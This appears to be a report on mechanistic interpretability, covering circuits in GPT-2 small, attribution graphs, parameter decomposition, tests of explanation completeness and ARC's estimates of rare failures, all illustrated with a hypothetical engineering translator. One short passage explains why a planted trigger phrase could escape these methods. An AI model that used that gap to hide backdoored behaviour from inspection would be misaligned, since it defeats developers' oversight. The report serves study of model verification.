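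Researchers found a larger gap when they looked at the model's mistakes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7 percent of these sentences right. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, counted only 884 errors in 100,000 sentences, probably in large part because they let the model choose only between the two names. They then ran the 26 heads with the model's other heads replaced by averages.

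The circuit did very well by the usual measure, preserving about 96 percent of the model's average preference for the right name. It agreed with the full model on 99.5 percent of the sentences the model completed correctly, but on only 15 percent of those the model got wrong. On the other 85 percent, the circuit produced the right name, so it explained a correct answer the model hadn't given. Under resample ablation, it reproduced 41 percent of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91 percent. Circuits from three automated methods reproduced between 11 and 42 percent of the errors under mean ablation.

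One objection is that errors tend to be close calls, which a slightly inaccurate circuit could easily reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. The gap remained in every test for indirect objects, but it narrowed on some other tasks.

To find out what the circuit lacked, they restored the omitted heads at selected word positions. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75 percent of the errors in a fresh set of sentences, up from 14 percent. Its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41 percent of the errors.

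Zhang and colleagues traced many of the 137 newly reproduced errors to a word that should have been irrelevant, the object that one person gives the other. Information about the object changed how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name, and the name movers then copied the wrong name. When they replaced that information with what the circuit would have received for "snack", the circuit returned the right name in 107 of the 137 cases.

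An account of the rod translator could likewise show correctly how the model usually carries the safety factor into the inequality, yet miss that an irrelevant word, such as the rod's colour, occasionally makes the model leave it out. The 26-head circuit is also incomplete in a more basic way. Zhang and colleagues left all the neuron blocks running when they tested it, so it identifies the heads that move the information but does not explain what the neurons do with it.

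### Following one output through the features

Finding a circuit by hand is slow, and a single attention head can serve several functions. Attribution graphs, which usually rely on transcoders, trace how features contribute to one output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a transcoder learns to imitate what a neuron block does to its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce activations.

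The method described in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) begins by replacing every neuron block with its transcoder. Investigators then add an error term that makes up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real block's output on the request they are studying. They also freeze the attention patterns and certain scaling factors at the values they had on that request. The resulting model gives exactly the original output for that request, and the links between features now involve only multiplication and addition. An investigator can therefore calculate each contribution:

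contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* = strength of *s* × effect on *t* of one unit of *s*

If a "safety factor" feature has a strength of 3, and each unit adds 0.5 to a later "multiply the load" feature, it contributes 1.5. The graph shows these contributions from the words of the request to the next token of the output. To keep the graphs manageable, the study traced only the 7,500 most influential features.

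Each graph applies to one request, since its error terms come from that request and would be wrong for any other. The rod request contains two numbers, 2,000 and two, and the model must attend to the right one when it writes the multiplier. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show what the heads passed on from the word "two" but not why they attended to it.

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that used attribution graphs to study its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison (2025) highlights the finding that the model used similar circuits to process the same prompt in three languages. This suggests that a translator might handle a French request for a rod largely as it handles an English one, although Claude 3.5 Haiku is a general commercial model and a small translator may not show the pattern as clearly. Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them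 satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. A certifier would also have to assess requests on which the method fails.

Other researchers have tried to learn more from the graphs with less labour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping features automatically, so that people have fewer to label by hand. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that faulty reasoning steps leave a recognisable structure in the graph. If faulty translations did too, an operator could flag them without knowing what each feature means.

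### Splitting the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders describe a model's activity with the help of a second network, which may work differently from the first. Parameter decomposition splits the original weights into simpler pieces. Each piece of a weight matrix *W* reads one direction, *v*, and writes one direction, *u*:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

With semicolons separating the rows, a small example is:

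(3, 1; 1, 3) = (2, 2; 2, 2) + (1, −1; −1, 1)

For the input (1, 1), the first piece gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0), so removing the second doesn't change the output. For the input (1, −1), only the second piece matters. A real weight matrix has no such obvious split, so researchers train the pieces to add up to the original weights while as few as possible affect the output on any one input.

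Christensen and Smith (2025) first tried this in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* on a two-layer network with one head in each layer. Each input contained a marker followed by some token and ended with the marker again, and the network had to repeat that token. The decomposition recovered the two-step mechanism they expected, with one piece in five of the six attention matrices and eleven in the sixth.

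They then decomposed GPT-2 small, using 96 pieces, on just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing two first-layer pieces, one for each part of Bryant's name, sharply reduced the probability of "basketball" and had little effect on "golf". When they suppressed the link from Woods to golf, the model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so it apparently stored the fact separately in each direction.

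Decomposing a model on so few sentences risks letting the training process build a new, smaller mechanism out of weights that those sentences don't need. Investigators would then be explaining something the original model never did. Christensen and Smith added a term to the loss to discourage this, and they describe their evidence as qualitative and specific to these tasks.

The most ambitious result of 2026 comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which broke a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces, leaving out only the matrices that turn tokens into numbers and back. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Many had recognisable functions. One responded to words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another to forms of "to be", mainly after "it" or "there".

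Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as unimportant on a given input only if removing it, wholly or partly, leaves the output roughly unchanged, no matter how much of the other unimportant pieces is also removed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training a program searches for the ones that change the output most.

Their analysis of "The princess lost her crown" shows why the strict test matters. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59 percent. They found six pieces that preserved this prediction with everything else switched off. Four carried forward the information that a princess is female, and two responded to the verb by making a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the probability rose to 90 percent, which made the explanation look complete. But when the search program partly switched other pieces back on in the worst combination it could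 find, the probability dropped below 0.05 percent. A set chosen to withstand this test needed 150 pieces, and even then the probability fell to 44 percent. Much of the model's work evidently consists of making rival answers less likely, and the six-piece explanation left that out.

They also studied how the model closes a bracket in "< u , v >", a task closer to writing formal statements. Removing two pieces of the model cut the probability of ">" from 55 to 5 percent. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so it still had the information that something was open, but not what kind. A translator with a similar fault might write invalid code, which a compiler would catch.

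### How much of a small model researchers can explain

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well their model predicts text when only some of the pieces are running. Prediction loss is lower for better predictions. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute at which it had predicted equally well:

| What is running | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
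| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The small difference between the losses represents a lot of what the model learned, because the last part of training improves the loss only slightly. The decomposition also fails under stronger attacks. A longer search found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that changed the output drastically.

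These figures measure how well the method identifies the model's working parts, which is only the first step in explaining the model. Bushnaq and colleagues analysed a few behaviours by hand, but they could not interpret some of the parts they encountered and did not work out how parts combine inside the neuron blocks. Their model is also less than a sixth the size of LAYA, the 421-million-parameter robot translator.

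The decomposition let the researchers deliberately edit the model by rewriting one piece so that it completed emoticons with a surprised face. However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers had also chosen this behaviour because a handful of pieces seemed to control it.

Researchers have studied some of the skills a translator needs more than others. Besides the work on several languages and on brackets, they have traced how models make verbs agree with their subjects. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits for filling in the documentation of Python functions, using a small network with no neuron blocks. One automated circuit reproduced 69 percent of the network's errors and 66 percent of its correct answers, which shows that a circuit can account for errors about as well as correct answers. The paper also cites a 2025 finding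 that models often accept wrong arithmetic because they check whether the stated numbers agree with each other, not whether the calculation is right.

Negation and quantifiers, such as "never" and "every", matter a great deal in a formal statement. Researchers found neurons for negation a decade ago, which shows that a network can register a negating word but not how it determines what the word applies to. Nobody seems to have published a circuit that covers the whole path from an English condition to a formal constraint.

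### What an explanation could reveal about the rod

Present methods are most useful when someone already has a request that the model gets wrong. Suppose the translator keeps the safety factor of two in the usual rod request but drops it when the user adds "for the blue gate". An investigator could copy activations from the successful run into the failing one, place by place, until the 2 reappeared in the inequality. If copying the activations at the word "two" was enough, the model had encoded the number incorrectly. If the investigator had to copy those at the point where the model wrote the constraint, the model had probably encoded the number correctly but failed to use it. The developers could then write fine-tuning examples aimed at that fault.

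An attribution graph might reveal an assumption the translator made without telling the user. If the translator writes 355 megapascals for a user who never named a grade of steel, the graph should trace the number to general features about steel rather than to a number in the request. A program that compares numbers can't check a condition such as "must not rust", but developers could train a simple detector to recognise the condition from the translator's activations. When the detector finds the condition, they could hold back any statement that lacks a matching constraint. This would catch dropped conditions even in requests nobody had tested, provided the detector recognised the wording.

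Kiloponds are harder to investigate, but an investigator could check whether the word activates the same features as "newtons" and "pounds" or only features for kilograms. It would be a warning if only the kilogram features were active. Finding the same features as for "newtons" and "pounds" would be only mildly reassuring, because the model could recognise a unit of force and still convert it wrongly.

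A slanted explanation on the outbound leg would be hard to find this way, because investigators would first need a reliable sign of slanting inside the model. A translator that called the 4-millimetre rod comfortable might just be repeating a common phrase.

A planted trigger is harder still, because patching and attribution graphs both begin with a particular request, and the investigator doesn't know which phrase sets the trigger off. Parameter decomposition covers all the weights, but it learns which pieces matter by running the model on sample text. If the phrase never occurs in that text, nothing in the decomposition's training rewards a separate piece for the trigger. The weights responsible could end up in the small remainder that the method always treats as unimportant.

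## Judging whether an explanation is complete

An investigator who has traced the safety factor through the translator still needs to know whether the explanation leaves out anything important. Researchers have several tests for completeness, but an incomplete explanation can pass most of them. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small looked nearly complete until Zhang and colleagues compared its mistakes with the model's.

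### Switching off the rest of the model

The usual first test is to switch off everything the explanation leaves out. Let *F* be the average amount by which the score for the right answer exceeds the score for a wrong one. Then:

faithfulness = *F*(circuit alone) / *F*(whole model)

If the translator's score for "2" is on average 4 points higher than its score for "3", and the circuit alone gives an average difference of 3.6 points, the circuit's faithfulness is 90 percent.

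The result depends on how the tester switches off the parts that the circuit omits. Suppose the translator uses the safety factor only when a certain head detects that the request is about engineering, and the circuit omits that head. If the tester replaces the head's activity with its average over the test requests, which are all about engineering, the head effectively stays on and the circuit passes. If the tester uses an average over text of every kind, the head is almost off and the circuit fails. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI calls the second average a slightly stronger test. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar dependence when they counted how many of GPT-2 small's errors the 26-head circuit reproduced.

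A faithful circuit may still lack parts that matter only when other parts fail. To check for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. Suppose a circuit omits the backup heads, and both it and the model lead by 4 points when nothing is removed. Removing the name movers lowers the model's lead to 3, because the backup heads partly replace them, but lowers the circuit's lead to 0. Testers can try only a sample of the possible removals, since 26 heads allow about 67 million combinations.

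### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's causal scrubbing replaces activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant, and it also tests what the explanation claims about the parts that matter. Suppose an explanation claims that one head in the translator carries only the safety factor. The tester runs the translator on the rod request, but gives that head the activity it had on a different request that also has a safety factor of two, perhaps for a beam under a 900-newton load. If the claim is right, the swap makes no difference. The tester makes all such swaps at once, repeats this with many other randomly chosen requests, and measures how much of the translator's performance remains on average.

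An average can hide the damage the swaps do. Suppose the translator's lead for the right number is 4 points on every request, and the swaps raise it to 9 on half of them and lower it to −1 on the rest. The average is still 4, but the translator now gets half the requests wrong. Random swaps also rarely include the most harmful combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues used a search program to look for it. Another problem, which Hubinger raised, is that an explanation can pass if it counts the whole model as relevant.

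Researchers can make the tests harder, for example by describing in words when each feature should be active, calculating its activity from that description alone, and running the model on the calculated values. Gao writes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests anyone can think of, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones. He adds that this creates a bad incentive, because nobody wants to write a paper that uses a stricter test but has results that seem only as impressive as those of earlier circuits.

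### Several explanations for one network

Passing a test would be stronger evidence for an explanation if only the true explanation could pass. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, then change one of its intermediate values inside the network to check whether the network carries it out. For example, a tiny network that adds three loads hanging from one rod, *a*, *b* and *c*, might add *a* and *b* first and then *c*, or *b* and *c* first and then *a*.

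The tester runs the network on the loads (1, 2, 3) and then on (4, 5, 9). To test the first explanation, the tester copies the value of *a* + *b* from the second run, which is 9, into the first run. The output should then be 9 + 3 = 12. To test the rival explanation, the tester instead copies the value of *b* + *c*, which is 14. The output should then be 14 + 1 = 15.

Now suppose the network stores the three loads side by side and adds them all in one final step, so that neither explanation is true. We can describe the stored loads in many equivalent ways, including (*a* + *b*, *b*, *c*). Setting the first entry to 9 and leaving the other two unchanged changes the loads to (7, 2, 3), and the network outputs 12. We can also describe the original loads as (*b* + *c*, *a*, *c*). Setting the first entry of this description to 14 changes the loads to (1, 11, 3), and the network outputs 15. Both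 explanations pass for any loads the tester tries.

Two papers from 2025 found that the problem is general. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues proved that if testers may describe a network's activity in any way, however complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any algorithm matches any network. They also perfectly matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Allowing only simple descriptions would rule out the most absurd matches, but it would still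 allow both descriptions of the three loads, which use only addition.

For the translator, this matters when rival explanations lead to different predictions about requests that nobody has tried. For example, one explanation might be that the model converts units by a general rule, and another that it looks up each unit. Both could pass every test on newtons and pounds, but a certifier could expect different results for kiloponds depending on which explanation they used.

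### Proving a bound

Another test is whether an explanation can be used to prove something about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest of several whole numbers, then used what they knew about the weights to prove a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy.

Running such a transformer on every possible input proves its exact accuracy. With four numbers from 1 to 64, there are about 17 million inputs, so this proof is very long, and it requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, the claim that the accuracy is at least 0 percent needs no work. Other proofs fall between these two and use the network's structure to avoid checking each case. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center,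 a non-profit research group, takes the results as a clear demonstration that shorter proofs explain better why the network is accurate.

The great advantage of a proof over the other tests is that omitting something important from the explanation weakens the bound but can't make it false. However, the bounds of Gross and colleagues became looser as the proofs became shorter, and ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. The difficulty is that a proof must allow for every way the network's parts could interact. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and 100 minor parts can each shift the lead by up to 0.1 points in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the wrong way, a total of 10 points, so it can't guarantee the answer. But if the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is rarely more than 3 points.

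A proof that used that fact would have to show that the shifts are unrelated, and it is very hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, mathematicians expect each digit from 0 to 9 to make up a tenth of the decimal digits of π, but nobody has proved it.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC therefore proposes to assume that there is no pattern until someone finds one, and to produce a best estimate instead of a bound. Wu (2024), *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applies this method to the transformer that picks the largest number, and the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But such an estimate can be wrong, and it has to change if someone later discovers that the hundred minor parts do push in the same direction.

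ARC defines explaining why a trained model performs well as deriving an estimate of its performance from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. A crude one is easy to produce. If a model chooses among ten options, someone who has not looked at the weights could guess that it is right 10 percent of the time. A better explanation should give a closer estimate, so ARC compares the estimate's error with the error that random sampling would give for the same amount of computing.

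The purpose is to measure failures too rare for sampling to find. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a detector *C* that returns 1 when a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the average of *C*(*M*(*x*)), where *M* is the model and *x* is drawn from the inputs it will receive. For the rod, *C* could be a program that returns 1 when the translator drops a safety factor. If that happens once in ten million requests, measuring the rate by sampling would take tens of millions of requests, whereas an estimate from the weights might not need any.

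### Counting surprise in bits

Closeness alone doesn't show that an explanation is complete, so ARC has a second measure, surprise accounting. It counts how surprising the model's behaviour still is given the explanation, then adds the surprise of every observation the explanation relies on that could have turned out differently. Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability *p* has log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit.

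total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. Somebody then notices that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, so the total falls to about 107.

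The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is an exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. Confirming this takes 23 observations: the last gate, 15 pairs of connections that either match or differ in whether they have a NOT, and 7 pairs of gates, each with one AND and one OR. The total is 23 bits, and nothing remains to explain.

ARC says that people fully understand a model when the total surprise, in bits, is no greater than the optimisation that went into selecting the model. Picking one candidate out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits of optimisation. If an explanation has more surprise than the selection accounts for, a better one probably exists. An explanation doesn't have to be elegant. When a network has simply memorised facts, such as a translator's knowledge that "rod" and "bar" can mean the same thing, a list of those facts can be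 the best explanation available.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* applied both measures to some of the smallest trained networks anyone has studied. The collection ranges from 8 to 1,408 parameters. The networks ARC has spent most time on read a sequence of numbers and must say which position holds the second-largest. They read one number, *x*, at a time and keep a short list of hidden values, *h*, which they update after each:

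new *h* = ReLU(*R* × old *h* + *w* × *x*)

*R* and *w* are weights, and a third set of weights turns the final hidden values into a score for each position. The smallest network in the study has two hidden values and reads two numbers, so it has 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 parameters.

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version of this network by hand, with *w* = (1, −1) and *R* = (−1, 1; 1, −1). If the network reads 3, its hidden values become (3, 0). If it then reads 5, they become ReLU(−3 + 5, 3 − 5) = (2, 0). The first hidden value is now the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and because it is positive, the network correctly picks the first position. If the second number had been smaller, the other hidden value would have been positive.

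The trained network does nearly the same thing. It compares the two positions using a weighted difference, *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, whose weights depend on which of six regions the input is in. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct weight is larger. The other two regions contain the inputs where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are equal. There the weights need to be equal too, and training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when *x*₀ and *x*₁ are almost equal. On a graph of *x*₀ against *x*₁, those inputs form two thin wedges with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate should be about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to what ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be that precise.

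The explanation involves about 40 bits of surprise. ARC checked the signs of the 10 parameters and whether each of the 4 in *R* was larger or smaller than 1, which accounts for 14 bits. Comparing *a*₀ with *a*₁ in four regions added 4 bits. In two regions they were equal to within 1 part in 2¹¹, which added 11 bits per region, or 22 in total. Making those weights nearly equal probably took work during training, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation involved and is fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood.

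Checking region by region works only because there are six regions. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and longer sequences take more steps. For the network with 32 parameters, which reads three numbers, ARC had to use approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the checking. Its estimates were about as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network, though it is less sure.

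| Parameters | Numbers read | Trained network's accuracy | Accuracy of a version built by hand | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more hidden values | Not understood |

The network with 432 parameters has 16 hidden values and reads ten numbers. ARC looked for features in it, as researchers do with language models, and found some that are easy to state. One hidden value is roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another is the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. After the network reads 3 and then 8, these values would be about 3 and 5. Two more depend on the largest number with one recent position left out, and a fifth is the amount by which the largest number so far exceeds the latest.

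It is sensible to compute the maximum of a sequence with each position left out in turn. For the sequence 3, 8, 5, these maximums are 8, 5 and 8. The dip to 5 shows that the largest number is in the second position and that the second-largest number is 5. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden values that is right 99 percent of the time.

Most of the trained network's other 11 hidden values depend on many others at once, and ARC could not match them to anything in its hand-built network. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and their errors grow as the features become more complicated. ARC can say what part of the trained network does, but it can't derive from this the network's 95.3 percent accuracy or which sequences it will get wrong.

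Sampling is hard to beat here because it takes so little computation. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Those runs give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard an equally good estimate from the weights, made with the same amount of computation, as a major breakthrough.

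GPT-2 small has about 290,000 times as many parameters as this network, and a 2-billion-parameter translator has about 4.6 million times as many. These ratios overstate the gap a little, because large models contain many similar parts and explaining how a translator handles rods doesn't require explaining the whole translator. Still, language models can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so ARC considers fully understanding these tiny networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models.

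### Attempts at the challenge

ARC invited others to try the 432-parameter network, and at least two readers reported partial results in the comments. One found that four hidden values closely follow a simple formula involving the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. This reader had not examined the other values in detail or fully worked out how the weights produce the pattern. Another found that removing almost any part of the network badly damaged its accuracy, and that the hidden values seemed to move along a spiral as the network read the sequence, with the angle recording the position of a number. Someone asked whether this description could be turned into an estimate of accuracy by deriving the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in the network's activity. The second reader thought it was close to that, but neither reader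 had produced an estimate that matched sampling.

ARC's later work went back to an easier case, untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks a statistical summary of the activity through the network without running any inputs. For example, if the input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*, the ReLU's average output can be calculated without sampling as *σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*. After a few layers the distributions are no longer exactly normal, so the method also tracks how they deviate.

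For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, these estimates beat sampling at computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million, sometimes by more than a hundredfold. The advantage was greatest for rare outputs, where a certifier would want it most. But it shrinks as networks get deeper, and training creates patterns that random weights don't have.

ARC has since turned the problem into a public contest. The current phase, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and entries are due by 17 October 2026. The networks still have random weights. AIcrowd says the ultimate goal is to find methods for trained networks, which it describes as "remarkably hard".

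Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to run ARC, gives its most ambitious goals about a 10 percent chance of success before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he separates two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

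### Whether to aim for full understanding

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up on reverse-engineering whole models, a change it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviours that matter in current models. It now starts from a task with a measurable result, such as uncovering a goal that researchers have hidden in a model, or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It tries the simplest methods first, including asking the model, and uses complicated ones only if those fail.

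In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* (July 2025), Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. His interviewer, Wiblin, summarised the alternative as picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. Taken literally, this approach would miss about one concept in five. A detector that looks for "must not rust" in the translator's activations might be acceptable with that miss rate if an engineer or a second program also checks the statement, but not if the detector is the only check.

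AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that the aim itself may be confused, because it may be impossible to describe a terabyte of model briefly enough for a person to grasp. The problem is milder for a small translator of about four gigabytes, but it remains. ARC avoids the objection by requiring only that a program can calculate with the explanation, not that people can read it. Like a test result, such an explanation would give a certifier a trustworthy failure rate, but it might not show which wordings to avoid.

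Gao defends the ambitious aim by comparing it to fixing software. A programmer can add lines that print a few values, run the program, and guess at the fault from the output. With a debugger, which shows everything the program is doing, the same programmer often finds at once that several assumptions were wrong. For example, the developers of the translator that drops the safety factor for a blue gate could add training examples about blue gates until the error went away, but without knowing its cause they couldn't tell whether it would come back for green ones. Gao also thinks that methods whose workings people understand are more likely to work on future models, or at least to show signs of trouble before they fail.

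He points to real progress. His team can now explain behaviours about as complex as the indirect-object task with around half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the 2022 circuit used 26 whole heads of 64 channels each. But his team trained new models to make this possible, so the comparison with GPT-2 small isn't quite fair, as he acknowledges.

One commenter on Gao's essay raised a more basic problem, which is that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires knowing the whole model, because hidden structure anywhere in it could change the answer. Settling for good informal arguments doesn't fully avoid this, because real models contain things like backup heads and heads that work against the right answer. The commenter still wanted the work to continue, and suspected that the two sides disagree more about what to promise than about what to do. On the other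 side, a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs seldom come with a plan for their use, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have given one.

Because of the hidden-structure problem, a translator's builders have to choose how complete an explanation they need. If they want to know why the translator sometimes loses a safety factor, or where to attach a detector, a partial explanation is enough, and they can measure its value by counting how many more failures they catch with it. They don't need to explain how the model would write a poem. Another commenter on Gao's essay asked whether researchers might find explanations that each hold for a small set of inputs, even if no single explanation covers them all. For a translator meant to accept only rods and beams in metric units, one such explanation could cover almost all of its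 intended use, provided that something stops other requests from reaching the translator. For example, a simple program could reject a request in kiloponds because that unit isn't on its list.

If the builders claim that nothing in the model will ever make it drop a safety factor, their claim covers every weight, including any that respond to a planted phrase. A partial explanation can't support that claim, and the ambitious methods can't yet support a much weaker one about only 432 parameters.

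ARC's kind of estimate would also need a formal definition of the translator's inputs and errors. Wu and colleagues describe their approach as suited to problems where people can state both formally, such as board games or formal mathematics. Nobody can write down a formula for the requests people will make in English, or for whether an inequality expresses what they meant. Builders could generate artificial requests from templates, each with a known correct statement, and estimate very precisely how often the translator fails on them, but that estimate wouldn't cover requests written by people.

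## Choosing or building a model that is easier to understand

The builders of a translator can choose a smaller model, train one whose parts are easier to interpret, or use ordinary software for some of the work, instead of taking an existing model and trying to explain it.

### Whether smaller means better understood

A small model has fewer parts, so investigators can study it more thoroughly. Suppose they remove each weight in turn to see what changes, and each test takes one second. Testing every weight would take about 14 hours for a model with 50,000 weights and about 63 years for a translator with 2 billion.

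Small models also have less room for knowledge of people, but they keep some. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. They note that models of this size can't represent abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. Yet one model had neurons that responded when a character was hungry. Stories are largely about what people want, so a model must represent some of that to predict the next word.

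A narrow model also has to pack its features more tightly. Korznikov and colleagues measured how readable neurons were by having GPT-4o-mini describe what each one responds to, then use that description to guess whether the neuron would be active in new passages. Random guessing scores 50 percent. Neurons from an ordinary model with 256 neurons per layer scored 56.5 percent, and those from one with 8,192 scored 66.7 percent. The trend is modest, and they sampled only 100 neurons from each model. To see the packing directly, they trained a block of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller block took over work from about 150 of the original neurons. One handled body parts after the word "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon".

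An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, describes a related difficulty. When features share a few dimensions, the weights connect parts of the model that never affect each other in practice. In the two-neuron example, the directions for "safety factor" and "rust" overlap, so anything that reads the rust feature also picks up some of the safety factor. Someone studying the weights might conclude that the model links the two, even if no request ever mentions both.

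Smaller models are usually weaker as well. According to a formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 models, making the neuron blocks 32 times wider lowers prediction loss by about 12 percent. A weaker model is probably also less stable, because it more often gives its top two tokens nearly equal probabilities.

### Holding most of the weights at zero

A large model with few connections may be easier to understand than a small model with many. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Keeping half, for example, would turn 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. The models started with all their weights, and the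 number kept fell gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

To measure how understandable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program looked for the smallest set of neurons and channels, or circuit, that could do it while everything else stayed at its average activity. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of roughly 86 percent for the right answer. Measured by the number of connections within them, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged the sparse model's performance on the task.

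The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer is active at any opening quotation mark. Another neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. That value determines which closing mark the model writes.

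The researchers also used a second circuit, which closes lists, to predict a failure. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and takes a high average to mean that one list is inside another. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to close a long nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. If a translator detected safety factors by averaging in this way, a certifier would know to test it on rod requests in long emails.

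Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If an ordinary small translator cost $10,000 to train, a sparse one would cost between $1 million and $10 million. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the expense of training "a terrible cost" and describes having to train a new model as a downside.

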